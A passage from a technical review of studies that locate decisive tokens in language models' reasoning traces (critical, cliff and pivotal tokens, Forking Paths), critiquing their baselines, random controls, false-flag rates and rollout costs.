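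Random tokens also scored higher than the vote on GSM-Hard, MATH500 and ARC, but lower on GSM8K and SVAMP. Neither control was consistently stronger, so a fair test needs both. Flagged tokens still scored 1.9 to 12.6 points higher than the better control on each benchmark.

Voting over paraphrases may be a slightly weak baseline. If a paraphrase changes the problem, as some of the robe examples do, its ten rollouts answer a different question but still count in the vote. The full method is less affected, because all its candidate answers come from the original question and the paraphrases only help it choose among them. The altered paraphrases can't have done too much damage, though, because voting over paraphrases did better on all five benchmarks than ordinary self-consistency, which samples 48 solutions to the original question and takes the most common answer.

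How the system chooses an answer seems to matter less than which token it chooses, at least when it uses a flagged token. Shi and colleagues replaced the consistency score with a majority vote over continuations of the original question, and accuracy fell by only 0.8 to 2.4 points, including a drop from 88.24% to 87.20% on GSM8K. They didn't combine majority voting with random tokens, so it isn't clear how much the random arm's success depends on the consistency score.

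Accuracy also rose as the number of alternative tokens tried at the same flagged position increased from three to ten, as one would expect if some of the benefit comes from having more attempts. The random arm had just as many attempts.

### How reliable is the baseline?

The shares in the table depend heavily on the accuracy of plain reasoning, and there is reason to doubt those figures. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *φ-Decoding*, tested the same Llama model with a method that simulates several steps ahead before choosing the next one. Their plain-reasoning scores of 31.00% on MATH500 and 58.91% on ARC are identical to those Shi and colleagues give. The scores for four other methods also match to the second decimal place on all three benchmarks the papers share. Separate runs would be very unlikely to match so often, so Shi and colleagues probably copied the figures.

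Copying published baselines is common practice, and Shi and colleagues say that they followed the original settings of the methods they compared. But if the baseline comes from a different set-up, some of the apparent gain from random tokens could come from a better prompt or a different way of extracting the final answer. Xu and colleagues report 70.28% for plain reasoning on GSM8K, seven points below the figure in the table. With their baseline, random tokens would account for 66% of the gain instead of 43%.

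Meta's own results are much higher. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 84.5% on GSM8K and 83.4% on ARC-Challenge for the 8-billion-parameter model. Compared with those scores, random tokens would have lowered accuracy on both benchmarks, while flagged tokens would still have raised it by 3.7 and 4.9 points. On the full MATH benchmark, Meta reports 51.9%, slightly above the flagged-token score on MATH500.

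Differences in prompting can account for much of this. In *GSM8K Evaluation Result*, a discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, tanliboy measured 76.95% on GSM8K with five worked examples in the prompt and 77.79% with eight. Another participant got 85.44% by using eight examples in Meta's style and formatting the prompt as a conversation, the format intended for the model. The set-up alone therefore changed the score by more than eight points, compared with the 4.68-point gain from random tokens.

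Some other results suggest that the low baselines may be roughly right for the prompts that Shi and colleagues used. Self-consistency reached 37.80% on MATH500 and 60.75% on ARC, and the paraphrase vote reached 40.60% and 61.63%. Xu and colleagues didn't test either method, so these scores can't come from their table. Voting often adds a few points to plain reasoning, so the scores would fit baselines of about 31% and 59%.

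But on ARC, choosing tokens at random surprisingly scored 14 points higher than a vote over 40 complete solutions. Restarting from random places may produce more varied answers than starting from the beginning, or the two methods may have differed in some other way, such as how they extracted the chosen option. The ARC share therefore deserves the most caution.

The gap between flagged and random tokens is more reliable than the share, because both arms used the same system and subtracting one from the other cancels the baseline. On GSM8K, the gap is 6.16 points whether plain reasoning scores 70%, 77% or 85%. The full method starts by generating an ordinary greedy trace for every problem, so the accuracy of those traces would give a better baseline from the same set-up.

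### Were the random tokens a fair match?

Shi and colleagues don't say whether they matched the random tokens to the flagged ones for position or uncertainty. Both affect the chances of recovery, and drawing tokens uniformly from the trace wouldn't match them on either.

In the validation on wrong traces, the flagged tokens came from early steps. If the random tokens came from anywhere in the trace, they would have been later on average. Later tokens in a wrong trace usually have lower success rates, so this mismatch would have made it harder for the flagged tokens to stand out on the first two checks. But it would have helped them on the replacement check, because the model had more of the trace left to rewrite after an early token.

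In the full method, whether random tokens fall earlier or later than flagged ones may depend on the benchmark. Shi and colleagues note that flagged tokens tend to occur later on MATH500 and GSM-Hard. Random tokens drawn from the whole trace could then fall earlier than the flagged ones and give the model something closer to a fresh start. This fits the results, because random tokens account for more than half the gain on three benchmarks, including these two. But there are only five benchmarks, and they also differ in difficulty, so the match could easily be a coincidence.

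A simple control would reuse the flagged positions from other problems. If the flagged token in one trace comes 30% of the way through, the experimenter would intervene 30% of the way through a different trace. The flagged and control interventions would then have the same spread of positions, so position could not explain any remaining difference between them. Shen and colleagues include a related control in their work on pairs of models, in which they replace only the earliest tokens.

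The more serious problem is probably that the model is less certain at flagged tokens than at random ones. Most tokens in a trace are nearly certain, such as the second half of a word or the equals sign after a sum, so a random draw will mostly pick those. Flagged tokens come from places where rewording changed the model's choice of token, and it probably had several plausible options there to begin with.

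This affects the quality of the substitutes. Where no token is clearly the most likely, the top ten may include a different operation or a different quantity to calculate first. Where the model gives one token a probability of 99%, the other nine have a combined probability below 1%. Many will be odd spellings or stray punctuation, after which the model may continue as before or go wrong. A random token therefore gives the system fewer useful alternatives, even with the same number of rollouts.

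The bound derived earlier also implies that nearly certain tokens cannot have done much harm. A uniform random sample will include many of them, which makes it an easy control to beat. Almost any method that prefers uncertain positions would have an advantage over it, whether or not the method uses paraphrases.

The experiment lacks a comparison with random tokens of similar entropy, or with the most uncertain token in the trace, using the same ten alternatives and the same consistency score. If accuracy on GSM8K with those tokens reached about 88%, paraphrasing would add little information beyond the model's own uncertainty. If it stayed near 82%, paraphrasing would add information that the original probabilities don't contain.

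Even with a perfectly matched control, this experiment would not test whether the flagged token caused the failure. The original token is one of the ten options, so the system can keep it and still improve the answer through new continuations. The benchmark results therefore measure how useful a position is for restarting and trying alternatives. The replacement check on wrong traces comes closer to testing causation, but it covers far fewer problems.

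## Cliff tokens: resampling just before and just after the flagged token

Lin and colleagues flag the point where rollouts stop succeeding. Ko and colleagues (first published in June 2026, later revised) look for a token where the success rate drops sharply, even if it stays well above zero, and call it a cliff token. They also drew new rollouts with the flagged token kept, which Lin and colleagues had not done.

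To find cliff tokens, they estimate success from 64 rollouts at every position in a trace. Let p₁ be the estimate just before a token and p₂ the estimate just after it. The token is a cliff token if

p₁ − p₂ > 0.1 + 1.645 × SE

SE = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/64 + p₂(1 − p₂)/64)

SE is the standard error of the difference, and 1.645 is the cut-off for a one-sided test at the 5% level. The formula tests whether the true drop is larger than 0.1, which is stricter than testing for any drop. The 0.1 comes from Bachmann and colleagues, who tolerated drops of that size when deciding whether a trace made steady progress.

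In one trace, Qwen3-4B was solving the first problem of AIME 2025, and its estimated chance of success fell from 0.69 to 0.34 at a single token. This drop of 0.35 exceeds the threshold of 0.236, which is based on a standard error of 0.083. At a second cliff token, the estimate fell from 0.44 to 0.16. The model then wrote "But wait", started to correct its arithmetic and reached the right answer. Neither cliff token was the arithmetic error, which was a miscalculated 443.

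The threshold ranges from 0.18 to 0.24. A token is flagged only if successes fall by at least 12 out of 64 rollouts when one of the two estimates is 0 or 1, or by at least 16 when both are around one half. If the estimated chance of success is below 18%, it cannot fall far enough for any token to be flagged. Llama-3.2-1B therefore had no cliff tokens in its 30 wrong AIME traces, where its success rate never reached 5%.

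### The search and the keep/delete test

Ko and colleagues tested seven small models: three Qwen3 models, three Llama models and Gemma-3-4B. Each model wrote one trace for each of 230 problems: 100 from GSM1K, 100 from MATH500 and all 30 from AIME 2025. The search took about 4,000 GPU-hours and found 709 cliff tokens in the 1,610 traces. Cliff tokens were more common in wrong traces than in correct ones for every model except Llama-3.2-1B.

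Of the 1,610 traces, 358 contained at least one cliff token. Ko and colleagues took the first cliff token in each of these traces and drew new rollouts from two prefixes, one ending just before the token (deleted) and one including it (kept). In the deleted condition, the model resamples freely from that point, so the test compares p_before with p_keep.

The table shows pass@1 for some of the wrong traces.

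| Model and benchmark | Traces | Deleted | Kept | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM1K | 21 | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.37 (0.23 to 0.50) |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH500 | 21 | 0.47 | 0.15 | 0.32 (0.19 to 0.47) |
| Qwen3-0.6B, MATH500 | 21 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.13 (0.05 to 0.23) |
| Gemma-3-4B, MATH500 | 14 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.09 (−0.01 to 0.19) |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM1K | 4 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.02 (−0.08 to 0.13) |

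On GSM1K and MATH500, the interval lies above zero in ten of the 14 combinations of model and benchmark, including all six for the Llama models. AIME adds only 11 wrong traces, too few to conclude much from.

The intervals come from a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly redrawing the data. Ko and colleagues redrew the traces 10,000 times, and each time also redrew the 64 outcomes within each trace. Redrawing whole traces avoids counting thousands of correlated rollouts as independent. Qwen3-4B has only four traces to redraw from, though, so its interval is probably too narrow.

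This comparison is much better controlled than comparing a rescued trace with an assumed success rate of zero. The two prefixes differ by exactly one token and both arms use new rollouts, so any difference in results must come from that token or from chance. Chance isn't a plausible explanation for the difference in the Llama models.

Ko and colleagues also emphasise that pass@64 reached 1.0 after deletion in every setting. This adds almost no evidence, because the selection rule made it very likely. A token qualifies only if the estimated success rate just before it is at least 0.18, and pass@64 is close to 1 even for prefixes with much lower success rates.

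Pass@64 is more informative when the token is kept. For Llama-3.2-3B on MATH500 it was 0.67, so 7 of the 21 traces produced no correct answer in 64 new attempts. By the same calculation, at least 30 of the 242 wrong traces with a cliff token had no successes when the token was kept, although all of them had some when it was deleted. In those traces, a single token seems to have been the main cause of the failure.

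### Why the drops shrink on new rollouts

On correct traces, the differences were often much smaller. For the three Qwen3 models on MATH500, deleting the cliff token raised pass@1 by 0.05, 0.01 and 0.05, and all three intervals include zero. Yet the original rollouts must have shown a drop of at least 0.18 at each of these tokens for the rule to flag them.

This is regression to the mean. When someone picks out extreme measurements and repeats them, the second set is usually less extreme, because luck helped make the first set stand out. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* gives the example of students with very high midterm marks, who on average get less extreme marks in the final without having become less able. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* warns that, without an equivalent comparison group, people can mistake this effect for the benefit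 of a health programme.

Suppose a token lowers the true success rate from 0.55 to 0.45. The rule flags a token only if the measured drop is at least 0.25, so it flags this one only when noise adds at least 0.15. The standard error of the difference is about 0.09, so this happens about 5% of the time. In those cases, the drop is at least 0.25 in the original rollouts but will average 0.10 in new ones.

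The average drop on new rollouts, weighted by the number of traces, is about 0.23 for the 242 wrong traces and 0.11 for the 116 correct ones. The average for the correct traces is well below the smallest drop that the rule can flag. Ko and colleagues do not report these averages or the estimates of false flags below, which are calculated from their published tables.

Part of the gap between 0.23 and 0.11 comes from sorting the traces by outcome. A token that truly lowers the chance of success from 0.6 to 0.1 is usually followed by a wrong answer, so most genuine cliffs of that size end up among the wrong traces. Flags that reflect only noise don't affect the outcome, so they make up a larger share of the correct traces. Over all 358 traces, the average drop is about 0.19.

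Ko and colleagues conclude that cliff tokens reduce success "even in traces that reach the correct answer". Their results on correct traces support this for Llama-3.1-8B, where the difference was 0.20 on GSM1K and 0.16 on MATH500, but not for Qwen3-8B, where the differences were −0.01, 0.05 and −0.01 across the three benchmarks.

### How many flags are false?

The chance that a token is flagged depends on how far the success rate truly drops. The table assumes that the success rates before and after the token average close to one half.

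| True drop | Chance that the rule flags the token |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% |
| 0.1 | 5% |
| 0.2 | 31% |
| 0.3 | 75% |
| 0.4 | 97% |

The rule tests every token, so even a false-flag rate of 0.3% per token adds up. If the success rate stays at 0.5 over 300 tokens, the rule produces 0.9 false flags on average, and the chance of at least one is about 60%. An ordinary 5% test would produce 15 on average, so the extra 0.1 in the threshold removes most of them. Still, Ko and colleagues found an average of only 0.44 cliff tokens per trace, and a single false flag is enough to put a trace among the 358 traces.

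The false-flag rate falls quickly as the success rate approaches 0 or 1. When the success rate is steady at 0.9, the rule flags about 0.02% of tokens, or one for every 18 traces of 300 tokens. The total number of false flags therefore depends on how much of each trace has a success rate near the middle of the scale. The published tables don't give that directly, but the types of cliff token can be used to estimate it.

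### Near-certain tokens as an accidental control

Ko and colleagues divide cliff tokens into three types:

- A deterministic cliff is the greedy token at a position with entropy below 0.056, which means that the model gave it a probability above 99%.
- An uncertain cliff is also the greedy token, but at a position with higher entropy.
- A sampled-off cliff is a token other than the greedy one, at a position with higher entropy, which the model happened to draw.

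Ko and colleagues' percentages correspond to 207 deterministic, 224 uncertain and 272 sampled-off cliffs. They left out the remaining six, which were unlikely tokens at low-entropy positions.

The deterministic cliffs are very unlikely to be real. Under the 1 − q limit derived earlier, none of them can lower success by as much as one percentage point, yet each had a measured drop of at least 18 points.

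The sampling settings reduce the true drop to zero when the flagged token has a probability above 99%. Each model sampled only from its most likely tokens, keeping just enough to cover 80%, 90% or 95% of the probability. A token above 99% is then the only one left, so every rollout started just before that token generates it first. Both sets of 64 rollouts therefore continue from the same prefix and have the same true success probability. The measured drops must be noise or the result of an unintended difference between the two sets.

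So these tokens can serve as a control group in which the correct number of flags is known to be zero. For Qwen3-8B, near-certain greedy tokens make up 69.1% of all tokens and received 46 flags. If noise affects all tokens equally, about 46/0.691, or 67, of that model's 96 flags are false. The next table repeats this calculation for each model. Its last column gives the average drop on new rollouts at the first flag, over correct and wrong traces from GSM1K and MATH500.

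| Model | Flags | Deterministic | Estimated share of flags that are false | Average drop on new rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 96 | 46 | 69% | 0.08 |
| Qwen3-4B | 72 | 32 | 60% | 0.08 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 84 | 38 | 58% | 0.13 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 124 | 37 | 46% | 0.15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 127 | 28 | 33% | 0.27 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 95 | 16 | 23% | 0.24 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 111 | 10 | 12% | 0.26 |

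Overall, about 290 of the 709 flags (41%) would be false. This estimate does not use the new rollouts, but they match it closely. The four models with the highest estimated shares of false flags also have the four smallest drops.

The estimate assumes that success rates are similar at near-certain tokens and at other tokens. Near-certain tokens may be more common late in a trace, when the outcome is mostly settled and false flags are rare. If so, the other tokens would have a higher false-flag rate than the estimate assumes, and the true share would be above 41%.

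False flags also offer a simpler explanation for some of the patterns Ko and colleagues describe. In both the Qwen3 and Llama families, the share of deterministic cliffs rises with model size. They suggest that larger models' errors come less from unlucky sampling and more from systematic preferences. But if larger models make fewer real slips, noise will account for more of the remaining flags. Because most tokens are near-certain, those false flags would mostly fall on near-certain tokens and raise the share of deterministic cliffs.

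They also found that at 44 of the 46 deterministic cliffs in Qwen3-8B, the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B would have written the same token. They interpret this as a bias that the model family shares. But any two related models should also agree at ordinary positions where the next token is nearly certain, such as the second half of a word.

None of this undermines the sampled-off cliffs, which are far too common to be noise. They make up 53% of the flags in Llama-3.1-8B, although non-greedy tokens at uncertain positions are only 5% of all tokens. Real drops should cluster at these tokens, because the 1 − q limit allows unlikely tokens to cause the largest drops.

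### Training on the three types

Ko and colleagues also used cliff tokens as training data. They ran the search on the GSM8K training problems and trained three of the models to prefer another token at each flagged position, with a separate version of each model for each type of cliff. Qwen3-0.6B scored 61.5% on GSM8K before this training. Training on deterministic cliffs raised its score to 63.7%, and training on either uncertain or sampled-off cliffs raised it to 66.8%.

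Part of that difference arose because the deterministic training set was only about a third the size of the others. With sets of equal size, accuracy was 63.7% for deterministic, 64.5% for uncertain and 64.0% for sampled-off cliffs. On Llama-3.2-1B, the deterministic version scored highest on GSM8K at equal size. On Llama-3.1-8B, it brought no gain, and the other two brought less than a point.

If deterministic cliffs are false flags, then the two smallest models got most of their gain at equal size without training on tokens that had caused a failure. The benefit might come from training on GSM8K problems in general. Ko and colleagues didn't include a version trained at random positions, which would help to settle this.

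### Looking at the whole trace instead of one token

Testing each token separately ignores the estimates at nearby tokens. After a real drop, the estimates should stay lower for some time. Averaging the estimates over twenty tokens before the drop and twenty after, with 64 rollouts per token, would reduce the standard error of the difference from about 0.09 to 0.02. A false flag usually disappears at the next token, because another 64 rollouts are unlikely to give a similarly low estimate by chance.

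In their first paper, Bigelow and colleagues analyse the whole series at once using Bayesian change-point detection. This fits a model in which the distribution of answers changes abruptly at a few places, and calculates how likely a change is at each position. Their later work supports this model, finding that with enough rollouts the distribution becomes smooth except at a few positions, where it changes suddenly, sometimes after a single token.

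The main weakness of pooling estimates in this way is that it can miss a real drop if the model recovers within a few tokens. A simpler remedy would be to keep Ko and colleagues' rule, draw new rollouts for every flag, and discard the flags that fail a second test. They already had new rollouts for the first flag in each trace, but used them to measure the average effect and left the list of flags unchanged.

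### Traces that recover

Of the 358 traces with a cliff token, 116 (32.4%) still ended with the correct answer. Ko and colleagues present this as evidence that a cliff token is a local trigger and that the model can later correct itself, as Qwen3-4B did after "But wait". Almost half of the 358 traces (47.2%) had two or more cliff tokens, so the chance of success often rose again between drops.

The recovery rate is close to what we would expect from the keep/delete test. The rest of the original trace is in effect one more rollout from the prefix that includes the cliff token. New rollouts from that prefix succeeded about 37% of the time, averaged over all 358 traces, so about a third of the original traces should have ended correctly whether or not the model detected a mistake.

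A genuine cliff token can make failure much more likely without making it certain. For Llama-3.1-8B, the 26 correct traces with a cliff token had an average drop of about 0.17 on new rollouts, so the token probably did lower the chance of success in many of those traces, even though they reached the correct answer.

The comparison between models is less reliable. The share of flagged traces that ended correctly rises with model size, from 27.6% for Qwen3-0.6B to 51.5% for Qwen3-8B and from 23.2% to 35.1% in the Llama family. Ko and colleagues suggest that larger models may be better at correcting themselves. But the 17 correct traces from Qwen3-8B had an average drop of only about 0.04 on new rollouts, so most of them had little to recover from.

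### Cliff tokens compared with critical tokens

Ko and colleagues also located critical tokens in the same wrong traces, using Lin and colleagues' definition. They then resampled from just before the first cliff token and from just before the critical token. Resampling before the cliff token had the higher average success rate in 18 of the 19 combinations of model and benchmark that they could compare. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM1K, the rate was 43.4% before the cliff token and 11.5% before the critical token. In the one exception, Llama-3.2-3B on AIME 2025, both rates were close to 1% or lower.

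A trace without the relevant token scored zero. This rule lowers the score for cliff tokens, because many wrong traces have none, whereas almost every wrong trace has a critical token by definition. On GSM1K, Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 60% of the time in the 21 wrong traces that had a cliff token. Scoring the other wrong traces as zero lowered this to 43.4%, which implies that there were about 29 wrong traces in all, eight of them without a cliff token.

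The definitions favour cliff tokens even more strongly, however. The prefix before a cliff token must have an estimated success rate of at least 18%, while the prefix before a critical token needs only one success in 64. The first cliff token also can't come after the critical token, because from there on the success rate is always below 5%. Resampling from the cliff therefore starts at the same place or earlier, where the trace is usually more likely to succeed.

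The result fits the view that a cliff token begins the decline and a critical token marks its end. It fits almost as well with the possibility that resampling from any earlier position would give a similar improvement. A fairer comparison would resample from equally far before the critical token, without looking for a cliff.

The success rates before critical tokens are well below the 30% that Lin and colleagues obtained, probably because Ko and colleagues used free resampling instead of masked replacement. The 30% would become 11.5% under the identity given earlier if the model drew the critical token 62% of the time and never recovered from it. The two groups used different models and problems, so the calculation shows only that the figures are compatible.

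For the same reason, free resampling understates how much replacing a cliff token could raise the success rate. Llama-3.1-8B gave its sampled-off cliffs an average probability of 20%. If a token with that probability had a success rate of 60% before it and 23% after it, forbidding the token would raise success to about 69%.

### Replacing the token with the greedy choice

In one small experiment, Ko and colleagues replaced all 17 sampled-off cliffs from Qwen3-8B with the greedy token at each position. Success increased in 15 cases, stayed the same in one and fell slightly in another. They conclude that these cliffs were poor choices the model made by chance.

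Fifteen increases out of 17 would be very unlikely if the greedy token made no difference and the comparison were fair. But the rule selected these tokens partly because the rollouts after them had gone badly. If those same rollouts were also used to measure the success rate with the cliff token kept, regression to the mean would produce some of the increases. Using new rollouts for both tokens would remove this bias.

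The experiment also lacks a comparison with harmless tokens. About 3% of all tokens in the Qwen3-8B traces were non-greedy, and replacing a random selection of them with the greedy token would show how often the replacement alone helps. The result does not extend to uncertain and deterministic cliffs, where the model had already written the greedy token.

### What random positions would show

Ko and colleagues ran no random-position control in the main experiments or the appendices. They did compare cliff tokens with all tokens on entropy and on how often the token is the greedy one, but this only describes the flagged tokens and doesn't test their effect.

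The missing control matters less for the keep/delete test than it did for critical tokens, because the average change per token can be calculated without it. *OPPO* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, defines a token's ideal credit as the change in success probability that it causes. Over a whole trace, these changes sum to the final outcome (1 or 0) minus the initial success probability. In a wrong trace, the total of the drops minus the total of the rises therefore equals the initial success probability. If a wrong trace starts at 0.6 and has 300 tokens, the average net drop per token is 0.002.

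The first cliff tokens in wrong traces had an average drop of 0.23 on new rollouts, which would be well above the average for random tokens. Even the Qwen3-8B average of 0.08 is about forty times the drop at a typical position in such a trace. False flags reduce the average drop but don't eliminate it.

Llama-3.1-8B solved 60% of its failed GSM1K problems when it restarted just before the first cliff token, but it might have done equally well from ten tokens earlier or from the beginning of the problem. Ko and colleagues have released their success estimates for the positions they tested in all 1,610 traces. Anyone could use these estimates to compare the cliff positions with random earlier positions and with a complete restart, without generating new rollouts.

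## Finding decisive tokens with fewer rollouts

Those estimates are worth reusing, because Ko and colleagues needed 4,047 hours on A100 graphics processors to produce them. The cost comes from restarting the model at every token. In a trace of T tokens, each rollout from token t generates about T − t further tokens. With N rollouts per position, the total is

N × ((T − 1) + (T − 2) + … + 1) = N × T(T − 1)/2 ≈ N × T²/2

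With 64 rollouts per position, a 300-token trace requires about 2.9 million new tokens, nearly ten thousand times the length of the trace. A trace ten times as long requires 288 million, about a hundred times as many.

The hours grew in the same way. The 700 GSM1K traces took 392 hours (about 34 minutes each), the 700 MATH500 traces took 2,087 (about three hours each), and the 210 AIME traces took 1,568 (about seven and a half hours each). The totals would have been higher if Ko and colleagues had not stopped testing a trace once its estimated success rate had stayed at zero for 20 tokens in a row. They probably lost very little by stopping, since even with a steady 1% chance of success, all 1,280 rollouts from those 20 tokens would fail only about three times in a million.

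Testing an already flagged token takes much less computation than an exhaustive search. In the middle of a 300-token trace, 64 rollouts just before the token and 64 just after it take about 19,000 tokens. Repeating this at ten random positions takes about 190,000 tokens, or 7% of what an exhaustive search uses. The search therefore uses most of the computation, and a more efficient one would leave plenty for controls.

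### Pivotal token search

The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), Microsoft's account of a 14-billion-parameter language model, describes a search that skips most positions. It looks for pivotal tokens, which change the success probability sharply in either direction:

1. Estimate the success probability at the start and end of the trace.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, stop.
3. Otherwise, cut the trace in two and apply the same test to each half.
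4. Continue until every segment either passes the test or contains only one token. Flag the single tokens that still change the success probability by at least the threshold.

The threshold is adjustable, but the main illustration uses 0.2, and Ko and colleagues cite that figure as the method's fixed threshold.

Suppose a wrong trace has 16 tokens. Its success probability is 0.60 until token 6 lowers it to 0.15, after which it falls gradually to 0 by the end.

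| Tokens | Success before | Success after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 0.60 | 0 | Split |
| 1–8 | 0.60 | 0.15 | Split |
| 9–16 | 0.15 | 0 | Stop |
| 1–4 | 0.60 | 0.60 | Stop |
| 5–8 | 0.60 | 0.15 | Split |
| 5–6 | 0.60 | 0.15 | Split |
| 7–8 | 0.15 | 0.15 | Stop |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.60 | Stop |
| 6 | 0.60 | 0.15 | Flag |

The search needs rollouts from only five prefixes, compared with 16 for an exhaustive search. In a 300-token trace with one such drop, it needs about ten prefixes and fewer than 200,000 tokens, instead of 2.9 million. Doubling the trace length adds only one prefix, but each further drop needs its own series of splits.

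Microsoft's researchers restricted the search to problems that the model solves between 20% and 80% of the time, because pivotal tokens are rare on very easy and very hard problems. The restriction also guarantees at least one split, because the success probability starts between 0.2 and 0.8 and ends at 0 or 1, a change of at least 0.2.

In the main illustration, GPT-4o begins a MATH problem with a 31% chance of solving it. It then writes "negative", although "product" was twice as probable, and success becomes likely. A later token, which had a probability of 12%, lowers that chance. Many other tokens in the trace were just as improbable but had little effect.

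The researchers drew 529 rollouts at each token for this illustration, so a change of 0.2 in probability is more than six standard errors. With 64 rollouts, two estimates of the same probability near one half would differ by at least 0.2 about 2–3% of the time. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* states that the search finds only pivotal tokens, which is true when the probabilities are exact. When they are estimated, a fixed threshold can also flag harmless tokens.

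Pivotal tokens are often not mistakes. In one example, the model can clear fractions from an equation by multiplying both sides by each denominator separately or by cross-multiplying. Both methods are valid, but the model succeeds more often after cross-multiplying. The researchers used such choices as training data, pairing a better and a worse token after the same prefix. Accuracy on MATH rose from 77.1% to 80.5% after this stage. As with the training on critical and cliff tokens, there was no comparison with random positions.

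### Drops that recover inside a segment

Now suppose that token 2 in the invented trace lowers the success probability from 0.60 to 0.25, and token 4 raises it back to 0.60. The probability is still 0.60 both before token 1 and after token 4, so the search stops there and misses both changes. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* acknowledges that the search is certain to find every pivotal token only if the success probability is "near-monotone", meaning that it moves almost entirely in one direction.

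Bachmann and colleagues prove that the success probability, averaged over all correct traces, never falls from one token to the next, but individual traces are much less steady. Across six models, only 15% to 45% of correct AIME 2024 traces met their test for steady progress, and between 5% and 41% contained a sharp drop. A correct trace has to recover from every drop, so the search is most likely to miss drops in these traces. It will still find a drop if it cuts the trace between the drop and the recovery.

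The weakness matters less for explaining a wrong answer. If the success probability returns to its earlier level, the token that lowered it is no longer making failure more likely.

Ko and colleagues tested a simpler shortcut on their own traces. They divided each trace into fixed-length chunks and compared the success estimates at the two ends of each chunk, using the same noise-adjusted threshold as for single tokens. Recall is the share of the 709 cliff tokens that this method found, and precision is the share of flagged chunks that contained a cliff token.

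| Chunk length | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 4 tokens | 60.2% | 40.7% |
| 8 tokens | 60.8% | 37.9% |
| 16 tokens | 62.1% | 35.9% |
| 32 tokens | 62.3% | 34.5% |

Ko and colleagues attribute the missed cliffs to recoveries within a chunk, and the false alarms to small drops that add up.

But recovery is probably not the main reason for the low recall. Longer chunks give the model more room to recover, yet increasing the chunk length from 4 tokens to 32 lowers recall by only six points. Most of the drop occurs when going from single tokens, where recall is 100% by definition, to chunks of four.

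Noise fits this pattern better. By the estimate in the previous section, about 41% of the 709 cliff tokens are false flags, which arise when two neighbouring estimates are far apart by chance. The two ends of a chunk never include both of those estimates, so most false flags should disappear. If they all do, the result is much better, because chunks of four found about 69% of the genuine cliffs with a quarter of the rollouts, and chunks of 32 found about 58% with a thirty-second of them.

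These results also don't measure pivotal token search directly. That search starts with the whole trace, so it can miss a recovery that takes a hundred tokens. But it keeps splitting the trace down to single tokens, so small drops that add up require extra rollouts without producing a flag. Running the search on the success estimates that Ko and colleagues released would show how many confirmed cliffs it finds.

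### Forking Paths

Researchers can draw a few rollouts at every position instead of skipping positions, and use neighbouring positions to reduce the noise. This idea grew out of Forking Paths Analysis, which Bigelow and colleagues presented at ICLR 2025.

The method starts from a greedy trace. At each position, it takes up to ten tokens with a model probability of at least 5%, inserts each in turn and draws 30 continuations. A second language model extracts the final answers. Weighting these answers by the probability of each inserted token gives the share of each final answer at that position. The method tracks wrong answers separately, so it works even when the right answer is unknown.

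In one example, the right answer was the actress Robin Tunney, and this was GPT-3.5's most likely answer until token 34. At that point the model had to name an American actress born on 19 June 1972. It wrote "Mia Sara", who was born in 1967, and the answers shifted sharply towards Mia Sara. Starting the name with "Robin" led to completely different answers. Some forks were much less obvious. In a problem about electricity use, the most likely answer depended on whether the model wrote an opening bracket or the word "by".

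Bigelow and colleagues locate such forks by reducing the answer shares at each position to one number, their distance from the shares at the start. They then fit straight lines to these distances, allowing sudden jumps between the lines. Using one number can hide a change, because a switch from one wrong answer to another may leave the distance the same.

They analysed 30 questions from each of seven tasks. At least one change point appeared in 27% of the traces on GSM8K, 63% on a task of joining the last letters of names, and 0% on simple questions about flipping coins. On three tasks, many change points came near the end. In a physics question, for instance, the shares of each final answer changed when the model first wrote its answer. Such a change point shows when the model settled on an answer, but the reasoning may have gone wrong earlier, or not at all.

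Each trace took about a million tokens, or $2 at the GPT-3.5 prices of the time. Bigelow and colleagues found about as many change points with 10 to 20 continuations as with 30, which would halve the cost. But they drew the smaller samples from the same 30 continuations, which makes agreement more likely, and they compared only the number of change points, not their positions.

The fitting software also tended to find false change points in traces where the answer shares hardly changed. The fix was to tune a noise setting by hand and add a little random noise to the data.

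### Pooling neighbouring positions

An AI agent called Silico carried out the research for *Forking Fast* (August 2026) and drafted the paper under human direction. The paper explicitly models the sampling noise. Bigelow and colleagues treat the answers at each position as independent draws, with each answer's probability equal to its true share at that position, so the counts follow a multinomial distribution. With only two outcomes, right and wrong, this is the model that gives the standard error of a proportion.

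The estimator relies on the pattern described earlier, with sudden changes at only a few positions, called forking points. It works in three stages.

1. An algorithm called PELT divides the trace into segments. It chooses the change points that minimise

   Σ C(segment) + β × (number of change points), where C = −Σ nₖ log(nₖ/n)

Here nₖ is the number of rollouts in the segment that gave answer k, n is the segment's total number of rollouts, and β is a penalty for each change point. Splitting a segment lowers the total C when the two parts have different answer shares.
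2. The estimator pools the counts from neighbouring positions, giving more weight to the nearest ones, but never pools across a change point.
3. Cross-validation sets the penalty and the pooling width. With 20 rollouts per position, the procedure holds out four, fits the model to the other 16 and repeats this for each group of four. It keeps the settings that best predict the held-out rollouts.

Suppose there are 20 positions with 20 rollouts each, and the success rate is 60% at the first ten positions and 20% at the last ten. Splitting the positions in the middle reduces C from 269.2 to 234.7. This reduction of 34.5 exceeds a penalty of 5, so the change point stays. Pooling the ten positions in each half with equal weights then gives 200 rollouts per estimate, which reduces the standard error in the first half from 0.11 to 0.035.

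### How much pooling saves

To test the estimator, Bigelow and colleagues built a reference set from 100 multiple-choice questions, with 200 rollouts per branch at every position. This took 1.77 billion tokens. They restarted Llama-3-8B-Instruct at every token and a DeepSeek reasoning model of the same size at every sentence. They checked how closely smaller samples matched the reference, with and without smoothing. They measured error as half the sum of the absolute differences between the answer shares, which ranges from 0 to 1.

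The table shows how many times more rollouts the unsmoothed estimates would need to match the smoothed ones, for the Llama model.

| Rollouts per branch | Restarting at every token | Restarting at every fourth token |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22.1 | 5.0 |
| 30 | 7.3 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 1.6 | 1.0 |

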